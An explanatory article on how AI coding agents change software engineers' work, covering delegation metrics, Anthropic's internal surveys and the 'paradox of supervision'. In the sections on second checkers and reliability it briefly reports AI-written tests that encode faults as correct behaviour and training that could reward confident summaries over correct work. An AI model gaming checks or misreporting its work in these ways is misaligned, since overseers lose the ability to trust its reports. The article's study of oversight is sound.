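# How AI is changing engineers' work: augmentation, delegation and the paradox of supervision

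## What engineers hand to AI, and the different ways of measuring it

Software engineers now hand much of their coding to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, for instance by reading files, editing code and running commands. Engineers who use agents type less code and spend more time directing the agents and checking the results. Researchers and companies measure this change in ways that give very different answers for the same people, so it is hard to summarize in one number. Engineers who stop writing code may also become worse at judging it over time.

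Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic can study customer sessions and internal code records that outsiders cannot see, but it also sells the product whose use it measures. Its staff took up coding agents earlier than most engineers, and its studies of them cover both software engineers and AI researchers who write code.

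### The job and its tools

Suppose a customer wants a button that exports invoices. Before AI, an engineer would first design the feature by deciding what the button should do and which parts of the program had to change. She would then write the code, along with small programs that check the feature automatically (tests). If something broke, she would look for the cause and fix it (debugging). A colleague would then read the change and ask for corrections (code review). After approval, she would merge the change into the codebase, the code that the whole team shares.

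Much of an engineer's work doesn't produce new features. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for the company's own engineers and researchers, lists eleven kinds of task, including understanding existing code, restructuring it, writing documentation and learning new languages. The work also changes with seniority. A new engineer may get a specific bug to fix, while the most senior people decide what the team should build.

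The first AI tools many engineers used completed code as they typed. In June 2021, the code-hosting site GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant that proposed the next few lines for the engineer to accept or ignore. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, engineers began to describe problems in words and copy the snippets of code it returned into their editors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) dates this chatbot stage at the company to 2023–2025.

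Agents made the copying unnecessary. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, works directly on the engineer's files and can run the program to test its changes. The tasks also got longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic cites estimates of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. By mid-2026 an agent could pass hours of work to other agents, and Anthropic's engineers were merging code so fast that human review had become a bottleneck.

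By the fall of 2026, people's attention was the scarce resource at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a Fortune article on the same study (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Few other companies are likely to be this far along.

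### Augmentation, delegation and the Economic Index

Augmentation means that a person and an AI work on a task together, or that the AI explains while the person does it. For example, an engineer might ask a chatbot why her program is slow, then rewrite the slow part herself. Delegation means handing a task to an AI, however much the person checks the result. Full delegation means doing so with little or no checking. If the engineer asks an agent to build an invoice button, reads every line of the result and sends half of it back, she has delegated the task, but not fully.

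The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, similarly sorts sessions into automation and augmentation, which Anthropic describes on the Index's web page as delegating to Claude and collaborating with it. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*. They used an AI model to assign each conversation in a set from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, to one of five patterns. The conversations were from December 2024 and January 2025.

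| Pattern | What happens | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The person hands over the whole task and adds little | Putting a document into a set format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The AI does the task, and the person passes back what happened | Pasting in each new error from a failing script | Automation |
| Task iteration | Person and AI refine the result together | Asking for figures in a draft marketing plan | Augmentation |
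| Learning | The AI explains something | How neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | The AI checks work that the person did | Looking over a database query | Augmentation |

On this count 43% of conversations were automation and 57% augmentation.

The definitions depend on who does the work, so the feedback loop's grouping makes sense even though the person stays in the conversation and may send many messages. In a feedback loop, the AI writes every version and the person passes along error messages from the computer that ran the code, whereas in task iteration the person contributes a judgment about what the result should be. Later developments tend to support this grouping, at least for pasted errors, because an agent that runs the code itself gets the error message directly, which shows that software could take over the person's part in the loop.

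How feedback loops are classified matters a great deal for engineers, because nearly all those that Handa and colleagues found involved coding and debugging. *AI's impact on software development* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the five patterns to 500,000 coding interactions from a week in April 2025. It classed 79% of Claude Code sessions as automation (43.8% directive sessions and 35.8% feedback loops). If it had counted feedback loops as augmentation, the automation share would have dropped to about 44%, and most sessions would have been augmentation. Anthropic acknowledged that feedback loops still need the user's supervision and input, and wrote that agents would probably force it to extend the scheme.

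The share of interactions counted as augmentation depends on how feedback loops are classified. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, used Economic Index data on 3,364 tasks from many occupations and reported that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. That figure includes feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of all interactions. Anthropic classifies feedback loops as automation, which would reduce the augmentation share to about 46%.

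The definition of a feedback loop has also become less clear. In its June 2026 Index report, Anthropic gives the example of a user who has an email edited and then asks for a more casual tone. That user is expressing a preference rather than relaying an error from a computer, which looks more like task iteration under the 2025 definitions. The report defines automation share as the share of conversations that are either directive or feedback loops, and describes these as cases where Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. That description fits a user who pastes in an error message better than one who asks for a different tone.

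The split between augmentation and automation also depends on the product. On Claude.ai it has stayed close to even. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation in November 2025, and the trade site PPC Land reported 53% augmentation for February 2026. Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through its API, and these exchanges may not involve a person. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77% of API transcripts were automation and 12% were augmentation. The steady figure for Claude.ai is therefore weak evidence that engineers' habits haven't changed, because engineers may have moved their work to Claude Code.

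Session logs also miss any work done after the session ends. An engineer can give a single instruction and then spend an hour going through the result in her editor. The Index classes that session as directive and counts it as automation, but her review makes it far from full delegation.

### Five meanings of "the share of work done by AI"

A statement that AI does some percentage of engineers' work can refer to at least five different quantities.

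The loosest measure is the share of work in which AI is used. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who said on average that 59% of their work involved Claude. The questionnaire offered answers in 20-point bands and did not define how much use counts as involvement, so an engineer who asked Claude one question during an afternoon of debugging might count the whole afternoon.

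The share of work that engineers say they can fully delegate is much smaller. More than half of the same respondents put it between 0 and 20%. Anthropic asked what they "could" fully delegate, which measures their trust in the tool. In practice they may delegate less, or more when under a deadline. The questionnaire also did not define "fully delegate", and Anthropic notes that respondents may have been thinking of tasks that need no verification at all or tasks that need only light oversight.

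A similar question led to a misleading headline in 2026. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users from many occupations what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* that about 33% of users chose 30 to 60%, 14% chose 60 to 90%, and around 4% said nearly everything. So about half of users said AI could do at least 30% of their work, but only about 18% clearly put the share above half.

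Companies often prefer to quote the share of merged code that AI wrote. Anthropic could attribute over 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before Claude Code. Its leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because the attribution has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Neither figure shows who chose what to build or whether anybody read the code closely.

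The share of decisions that AI makes is a more direct measure of who is in charge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions, so either figure alone gives a lopsided picture.

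The last measure is the Economic Index's automation share, which was 79% for Claude Code in April 2025. It counts sessions, so a two-minute fix has the same weight as an afternoon of work by an agent.

A hypothetical week shows how much these measures can differ even when all of them are accurate. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours. She spends 16 of them without AI, in meetings, sketching a design, or writing delicate code by hand. She uses AI in the other 24, spending 6 on tasks that she hands to an agent and hardly checks, and 18 working alongside the AI or carefully reviewing its output. By Friday she has merged 500 lines of code, of which the AI wrote 400.

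| Measure (invented week) | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work in which AI is used | 24 of 40 hours | 60% |
| Work fully delegated | 6 of 40 hours | 15% |
| Merged code written by AI | 400 of 500 lines | 80% |

All three figures are true of the same week. The first two are shares of her time, and the third is AI's share of the merged code, which is high because AI produces lines quickly. That share would be 80% whether she had read all 400 of the AI's lines or none of them. It also depends on how wordy the AI's code is. If the agent had solved the same problems in 100 lines, its share would have been 100 out of 200, or 50%, and her hours could have been the same.

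### The paradox of supervision

In the invented week, 18 of the 24 hours with AI depend on the engineer being able to tell good code from bad. Anthropic uses the phrase "paradox of supervision" to describe how using AI well requires supervising it, which takes coding skill that may fade when AI does the work through which engineers used to practice it.

No single kind of evidence can settle whether this happens, or how fast. The paradox itself is an argument, and one can examine its steps before looking at any data. Surveys and interviews are the main source on work that nobody would have done without AI, since only the engineer knows what she would otherwise have skipped, but people can misjudge their own speed and skill. Session logs record what engineers asked for, but not what happened afterwards. Company records start when code is merged, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its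 value. Randomized trials, in which chance decides who works with AI, can test whether AI causes a change in speed or learning, though a trial of a few hours cannot show what years of delegation do to a person. Direct observation shows how engineers check an agent's work, usually for a small number of engineers. Employment data cover far more people and bear on the slower problem of whether companies still hire the junior engineers who would later do the supervising.

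## The argument that relying on AI erodes the skill to supervise it

The paradox of supervision predates AI coding tools. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers often considered operators unreliable and automated as much of the job as possible. This left operators with the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate, which tended to be the hard ones, and took away the routine work that had kept them in practice for those tasks.

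Operators still had to take over when the automation failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, whereas a beginner's output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only watches may turn back into a beginner, yet he has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. He also loses knowledge, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

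The operator also had to watch the automation and notice when it went wrong. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Closer attention would have solved only part of the problem. A company installs a control system because it makes decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. He can't redo the computer's work in time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

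Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

### The same argument about code

In December 2025 Anthropic applied the argument to code in the study of its own engineers. One engineer worried less about being unable to work without AI than about being unable to use it safely. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), an engineer at a big technology company who has been coding for over a decade, describes losing some of his own skill. When he tried a coding test, he found that he could have taught the solution but could not write it, although he still knew how to design a system. This is one person's account of losing the ability to write code. The paradox predicts that such a loss would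 lead him to miss errors in an agent's work, but he doesn't describe that happening.

Some of Bainbridge's account fits software badly. An engineer who reviews a change can stop, read it again and run it, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds to act. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her points about fading knowledge and later generations of operators apply to software more easily, since they don't depend on speed.

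Agents may bring some of the time pressure back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its supervisor can review them. After many requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Five premises and how to test them

The argument needs five premises, and different evidence would test each of them.

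| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| AI output contains errors that matter | The number and cost of faults left in AI-written code after it has passed its tests |
| People must catch them | The share of those faults that automatic tests and AI reviewers miss |
| Catching them takes the skill of doing the work | Catch rates of strong and weak coders who review the same code with planted errors |
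| That skill fades, or never forms, without practice | Repeated tests of the same people working without AI; for beginners, randomized trials of learning with and without AI |
| Delegation removes the practice | Records of what engineers do once they delegate, including how much they still debug and read code |

There is good evidence that AI-written code contains errors, but some of it is less relevant to supervision. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) counts 86,726 errors in code from seven models, but covers only code that failed to compile or crashed. An agent that runs its own code will see most such failures. The errors a person has to catch are in code that runs and gives a wrong answer.

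Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, looked for such errors. They had agents write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, kept the 48 versions that passed 200 test cases, and ran each on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, but the other 21 did, nearly all on fewer than one input in a thousand, so passing the tests had not shown that a program was correct. Whether such rare faults matter depends on what the program is for.

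The premise about fading skill combines two claims. Experienced engineers may lose skills they had (skill atrophy), and new engineers may never gain them (a failure of skill formation). A trial with beginners can support the claim about formation without providing evidence about atrophy. Session logs offer some evidence on whether expertise helps people direct an agent. Randomized trials, including one that Anthropic ran with software developers, test how AI affects learning.

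The premise about lost practice is easy to overstate, because delegation can replace one kind of practice with another. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) writes that most of his judgment as an engineer came from thousands of small experiences, such as debugging failures, reviewing other people's code and living with designs that turned out badly. Agents let engineers skip much of the debugging, but an engineer who supervises agents may review more code than before. How much skill she keeps depends on how carefully she reviews and on whether reviewing code teaches as much as writing it.

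### A simple model of escaped errors

Even if all five premises are true, software won't necessarily get worse, because AI may improve faster than people lose skill. A simple formula shows how the two changes combine:

escaped errors = changes × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A change is a piece of code the team merges. The error rate is the share of changes with a serious error, and the catch rate is the share of those errors the reviewer finds. The numbers below are invented.

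| Invented case | Changes | Error rate | Errors | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better AI, weaker reviewer | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Better AI, break-even | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| More changes, original reviewer | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 80% | 80 |
| More changes, same escapes as at the start | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 95% | 20 |

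At the start, the reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors and 20 escape. A better model then cuts the number of errors to 50, but the reviewer is out of practice and catches only half of them. Now 25 escape, so the software is worse even though the AI has improved. The reviewer would have to catch 60% of the 50 errors to keep the number that escape at 20.

The number of changes can matter more than the loss of skill. If AI makes code so easy to produce that the team merges 8,000 changes, a reviewer who is as good as ever lets 80 errors through. To keep that number at 20, she would need to catch 95% of errors while reading eight times as much. The team might accept more than 20, though, since the share of changes with an error that gets through would still fall from 2% to 1%, and the additional changes may be worth the additional errors.

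AI could also become so good that the reviewer's skill no longer matters. With 1,000 changes and an error rate below 2%, fewer than 20 errors get through even if nobody checks anything. With 8,000 changes, the error rate would have to be below 0.25% for the same result.

A reviewer's catch rate can fall even if her skill hasn't changed. Suppose a model makes 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and she catches all the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. If the next model makes only the hard errors, her catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, though she still catches 30 of those 50. A study of skill atrophy therefore has to give people errors of the same difficulty each time.

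### Adding a second checker

A team can add a second checker, such as automated tests or an AI reviewer. Suppose that the engineer and an AI reviewer each catch 80 of the 100 errors at the starting point. If they miss the same 20, all 20 still escape. If their misses are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one is no more likely to get past the other, the AI reviewer catches 16 of the 20 errors the engineer missed, and 4 escape. If they never miss the same error, none escape.

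The useful number is therefore the second checker's catch rate on the errors the engineer missed. If 8,000 changes contained 400 errors, two independent checkers who each caught 80% would let 16 through, so the engineer would not need to reach 95%. If the AI reviewer caught only half of the errors the engineer missed, 40 would get through.

Separately written programs often don't fail independently. Engineers had hoped that running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote would cancel out the faults in any one of them. In the 1980s, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a missile interceptor program. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent,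 and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

The agents that Ron and colleagues tested behaved similarly. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake in geometry, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting gave less than half the gain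 that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

These experiments concern programs that fail together, and reviewers might behave differently. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents that an AI had written. One review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, which may just be a better reviewer. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five AI code reviewers and found that adding a second one mostly turned up the same bugs and more false alarms. In 19 of 150 samples, none of the five found anything.

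This problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend as models become more capable. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of undetected errors could still fall.

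An AI reviewer can also lack the information it needs. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a reviewer with no statement of what the code is for can only compare the code with itself. One function in his small experiment had the fuel reserve times for jets and piston aircraft swapped. Claude defended the wrong figures in all five runs, while Gemini caught the error every time. All four AI reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule. Tests based on the rules caught every error, although whoever wrote those tests knew where the errors were.

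Automatic tests have the same weakness when an AI writes them from the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 changes from three open-source projects and had an AI write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests treated the fault as correct behavior, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. This is partly because the AI revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or ran out of attempts, a procedure that copies common practice. A test that confirms a fault does lasting harm because it fails when somebody fixes the fault.

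AI writes more useful tests when it works from a description of what the code should do. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had models write such a description and then write tests from it without seeing the code. Fewer of the resulting tests confirmed the bug, and more found it. AI-written tests can also find more bugs than human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69% of 29 real bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. This comparison favors the AI because it looks at tests for the moment when somebody fixes a bug, whereas people had written theirs for general purposes.

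A second checker thus reduces reliance on the engineer's skill, but usually by less than its catch rate suggests. It helps most when it works from information that did not come from the code.

### Compilers also removed a skill

Engineers have given up low-level skills before. Early programmers wrote instructions close to the machine's own. Compilers, which translate more readable code into machine instructions, made this unnecessary for most programmers. Some of Anthropic's engineers see AI as the next step, with English as the programming language. One told Anthropic that the earlier step had a drawback, because most engineers lost their deep understanding of how programs handle memory. The profession carried on without that understanding.

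The comparison with compilers is weakest on reliability. Engineers rarely read a compiler's output because it is almost always correct. A compiler also starts from source code that settles what the program should do, whereas a request in English leaves much of that open. When the request is vague, Zietsman points out, the model's assumptions decide how the code handles unusual cases. A specification that a computer can run would expose code that departs from it, so the comparison improves as engineers write more precise specifications. But a specification that precise is itself a kind of program, and somebody needs the skill to write it and find its mistakes.

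Perhaps only a few specialists need to keep the old skill, as with compilers today. Bainbridge discussed a similar arrangement, in which the person who watches the plant calls a more experienced supervisor when something goes wrong. She noted that the supervisor won't be able to take over either if he is out of practice.

### Lost skills can come back

One engineer told Anthropic that their skills were definitely fading but could come back if needed. Malouf's experience gives this some support, because he still understood the solution he couldn't write, and a person in that position may need only a few weeks of practice. Software engineers also usually have more time to relearn a skill than the operators of a failing power plant do.

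However, the engineer has to notice that her skill has faded, which is hard because she doesn't see the errors she misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating any that the reviewer misses as a sign that she needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge rejected a related idea for industrial plants, warning that operators would stop trusting the computer if managers artificially raised its failure rate to keep them alert. Extra suspicion is probably less harmful in code review, though it slows the work.

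Relearning also doesn't help a new engineer who never had the skill. Regular practice without AI would help both new and experienced engineers, and it would make the premise about lost practice false. But this practice takes up some of the time that delegation saves, so a company under pressure to ship may well drop it.

### AI may become too reliable to need the check

This objection depends most on how AI develops, and the evidence for it is growing. More than half of the agent-written interceptor programs never failed in a million runs, and stronger models have come out since. AI reviewers can also be very good at finding errors. In a test by Mahmud, described in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy versions.

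The same models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. At those rates, an AI reviewer would raise between 18 and 531 false alarms on the 900 correct changes in the invented starting case, and somebody would also need skill to sort them from the real errors. Song's reviewers, who worked on a wider range of errors, missed far more than 3.5%, so a result on hardware modules may not hold for other code.

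Even if an AI rarely makes errors, the problem remains when those errors are serious. The rarer they are, the less practice people get at handling them, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most training for their operators. To establish that its AI is reliable, a company also has to estimate how many errors escape, which requires somebody who is able to find them. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training can reward confident summaries over correct work.

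Teams can decide separately for each kind of code whether to keep reviewing it. A team could reasonably stop reviewing the code for an internal chart long before it stops reviewing the code that handles payments.

### Supervision may need other skills

Osmani lists decision making, specifying, steering and verifying as the skills he would practice for working with agents. The engineer Thomas Sheridan also treats directing a machine as a job of its own in his account of supervisory control. If that is right, an engineer who delegates every day gets more practice at supervision, and Malouf's trouble with a coding test matters little.

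Some errors fit this view well. Catching the swapped fuel reserves took knowledge of aviation rules, which years of writing code by hand would not have supplied. Catching others, though, seems to require a close understanding of code. The wrong circle in the interceptor programs looked reasonable and passed 200 test cases, so a reviewer would have had to follow the calculation to find the error.

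Osmani's history suggests a compromise between the two positions. Specifying and verifying may well be different skills from coding, but he learned his judgment largely by coding. He warns that engineers three years into their careers may get plausible code before they have learned to judge it. They might learn to judge it in another way, such as by predicting where an agent's code will fail and then checking. Researchers could test this by giving code with the same planted errors to engineers who learned mainly by directing agents and to engineers who learned by writing code, then comparing the share of errors each group catches.

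## What engineers at Anthropic said in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them in depth. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, the report published that December, covers both sides of the paradox of supervision, because the same people described what they delegated to Claude and whether they thought delegating was weakening their skills.

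### Who answered

Anthropic got 68 responses by posting in internal Slack channels. It also chose 20 teams across research and product and messaged 207 of their members, of whom 64 (31%) responded. It then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic thinks keen users of Claude, and people with strong opinions for or against it, were more likely to take part. Keen users would raise the usage figures, while people with strong opinions could skew the results in either direction.

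Anthropic asked for respondents' names at the start of its questionnaire, so employees with a low opinion of the company's main product may have softened their answers. Anthropic mentions this as a reason the results may be biased in Claude's favor. On some questions, asking for names could have had the opposite effect, because people may not want to tell their employer that an AI could do most of their job or that they are losing their skills.

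### The main numbers

| Subject | What the questionnaire asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of work that involves Claude | 59% on average, up from 28% a year earlier |
| Productivity | How much more or less they get done in the same time | 50% more on average, up from 20% more a year earlier |
| Additional work | Share of work done with Claude that no one would have done otherwise | 27% on average |
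| Enjoyment | Share of work done with Claude that they would not have enjoyed doing themselves | 44% on average |
| Full delegation | Share of all their work that they could fully delegate | 0–20% for more than half of respondents |

The 27% figure for additional work is a share of the work done with Claude. It is roughly 16% of all work (27% of 59%), assuming that heavy and light users gave similar answers.

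Most of these averages are less exact than they look, because respondents chose from bands 20 points wide. If Anthropic counted each answer as the middle of its band, someone who did no additional work counted as 10%. The true average for additional work could then be anywhere from 17% to 37%, though it is probably not close to either end.

The productivity question offered one answer for getting less done, one for no significant change and six for getting more done. An engineer who got 30% less done with Claude could not report the size of the loss, and respondents who saw mostly gains listed may have assumed that a gain was the normal answer. The highest answer, more than 100%, had no upper limit, and 14% of respondents chose it. The average depends partly on the number Anthropic assigned to them. If Anthropic had assumed that they tripled their output instead of doubling it, the average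 would have been 14 percentage points higher.

The comparison with the year before relies on respondents' memory. They reported their earlier use of "Claude/other AI tools" but their current use of Claude alone, so use of Claude may have grown even faster than reported. Anyone who had joined Anthropic within the year also had to describe a previous job. A large increase is still easy to believe, since Claude Code had not come out in August 2024.

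The productivity gain is harder to accept as reported. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. Anthropic replies that the conditions that made AI less useful in that trial, such as large codebases that the developers already knew well, resemble those in which its own engineers avoid using Claude. This could explain why Anthropic's engineers gained more than the developers in the trial, but it doesn't show that they estimated their gains more accurately.

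Additional work also makes it hard to estimate how much time AI saves. METR (2026) suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of how long all their current tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks they would never have started. An engineer who gets a data dashboard from Claude in an hour might count the week it would have taken to build by hand, even though she would not have built it without Claude.

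### More output, but only a little less time

Respondents also reported how Claude affected the time they spent and the amount they produced on each of eleven kinds of task. In almost every category, they reported a modest decrease in time spent and a larger increase in output.

This makes sense because the questions were about categories such as debugging, rather than individual bugs. Suppose an engineer used to fix ten bugs a week and spent an hour on each. With Claude, each bug takes her half an hour, and she fixes 18 a week. Her debugging time has fallen only from ten hours to nine, but she fixes 80% more bugs.

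The modest average also includes respondents who spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Several said they had to debug and clean up its code, or work hard to understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they tested more thoroughly, explored new codebases, or kept going on problems they would once have dropped. Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time were choosing tasks whose results they could check quickly. It could not tell what they did with the time they saved.

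Some of the time saved presumably went into additional work. Engineers mentioned documentation, tests, dashboards and small tools that sped up other tasks. They also fixed "papercuts", minor annoyances such as badly organized code that nobody had found time for. In Anthropic's sample of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, 8.6% of tasks were fixes of this kind. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem, which would have taken too long by hand. Engineers had left much of this work undone when they had to do it themselves, so it may be worth less per hour than their main work.

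### What engineers handed over

In the interviews, engineers gave many reasons for handing over some tasks and keeping others. Most of them come down to a comparison of time. Delegating is worthwhile if:

time to explain the task + time to check and correct the result < time to do it oneself

Suppose a chart would take an engineer an hour to make. If she needs five minutes to describe it and five to check it, she should hand it to AI. A change to her team's job scheduler might also take an hour, but if she would need half an hour to explain how the system works and 40 minutes to check the result, she should make the change herself.

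Engineers liked to delegate tasks with results that were easy to verify. They also delegated self-contained pieces of a project, because Claude could write these without knowing much about the rest. One engineer called Claude's lack of context the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. This engineer knew a great deal about their team's code that Claude did not, and doing the work was often quicker than writing all of that down. Another engineer rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes.

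Engineers also readily gave Claude low-stakes work, such as a throwaway script for a single experiment, because a mistake would do little harm and they could check the code lightly.

Some preferences about what to delegate had little to do with saving time. People tended to keep tasks they were excited about and hand over ones they were putting off, since starting a conversation with Claude took less effort than starting the task. They would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude, but they would have enjoyed the rest, so dullness explains only part of what they used it for.

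Engineers generally kept high-level design, strategy and decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organization for themselves, partly because delegating this work may save little time. An engineer may have learned over several years why two teams disagree about a design, and explaining that to Claude would take a long time. It is also hard to check a judgment of taste without thinking the problem through again. Consistent with this, design and planning showed the smallest productivity gains in the survey. Many engineers expected what they kept for themselves to change as models improved.

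The need for checking also helps explain why more than half of respondents thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, though they used Claude in 59% of their work on average. They described going back and forth with Claude and validating what it produced, especially on complex or high-stakes tasks. The lowest answer option was 0–20%, so some of them may have thought they could fully delegate nothing. The higher figures in the 2026 survey reported by The Decoder don't measure progress since then, because that survey asked a different question of people in many occupations.

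Engineers disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own field. Some used it for unfamiliar work because it saved them the most effort there. One engineer who didn't know Linux well let Claude handle simple infrastructure problems. Others stayed on familiar ground so that they could follow everything it did. As a reason for caution, a security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, with a flaw that only someone with experience would have seen.

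Delegating work to AI can weaken supervision whether or not the work is in the engineer's field. An engineer may not know enough to catch a serious mistake in work outside her field. She can catch one in her own field today, but each task she delegates is practice that might have kept her knowledge fresh.

### How trust grew

Many engineers started with small requests and moved on to harder ones. One began by asking basic questions about the programming language Rust and ended up using Claude Code for all their coding. Another said their use of Claude Code had grown in a similar way to their use of Google Maps. They first used Maps only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes where they were unsure of the last mile, and eventually for their daily commute, following its suggestions without question.

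Some of this trust was deserved, because the models were improving. But a driver soon finds out whether a route worked, whereas code with a hidden fault may run for months before anyone notices. Until then it looks like another success, so the engineer is inclined to check less. Success on easy tasks is also limited evidence that a model will succeed on hard ones. An engineer who relaxes while delegating harder work may check less carefully as errors become harder to find.

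### What engineers thought was happening to their skills

Engineers said they could do a wider range of work. Some who normally worked on servers and databases built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualizations. One back-end engineer produced a complex interface that surprised the company's designers, and credited Claude. The engineer could not have built it on time alone and thought Claude had done a far better job than they would have. Claude increased what the engineer could deliver, but the engineer's lack of comparable skill suggests that they would have struggled to spot a subtle flaw in the result.

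Others had noticed that they were picking up less knowledge incidentally. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses that learning. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them immediately when talking to teammates, but now had to ask AI. Another worried that skipping the easy version of a task would leave them less prepared for a harder one.

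The survey suggests that these losses could affect important skills. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents, while 42% used it daily to understand code and 37% to build new features. Osmani said debugging was one of the experiences that gave him his judgment as an engineer. Asking Claude to explain code is less of a concern, since an explanation can teach the person who reads it.

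One senior engineer felt fairly safe because they had learned the hard way and mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like. They thought that earlier in their career they would have needed a lot of deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Some engineers did make that effort. One occasionally solved a problem without Claude, even when sure that Claude could do it, to stay sharp. TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* reports that an Anthropic engineer publicly warned against "cognitive surrender" from giving AI too much control.

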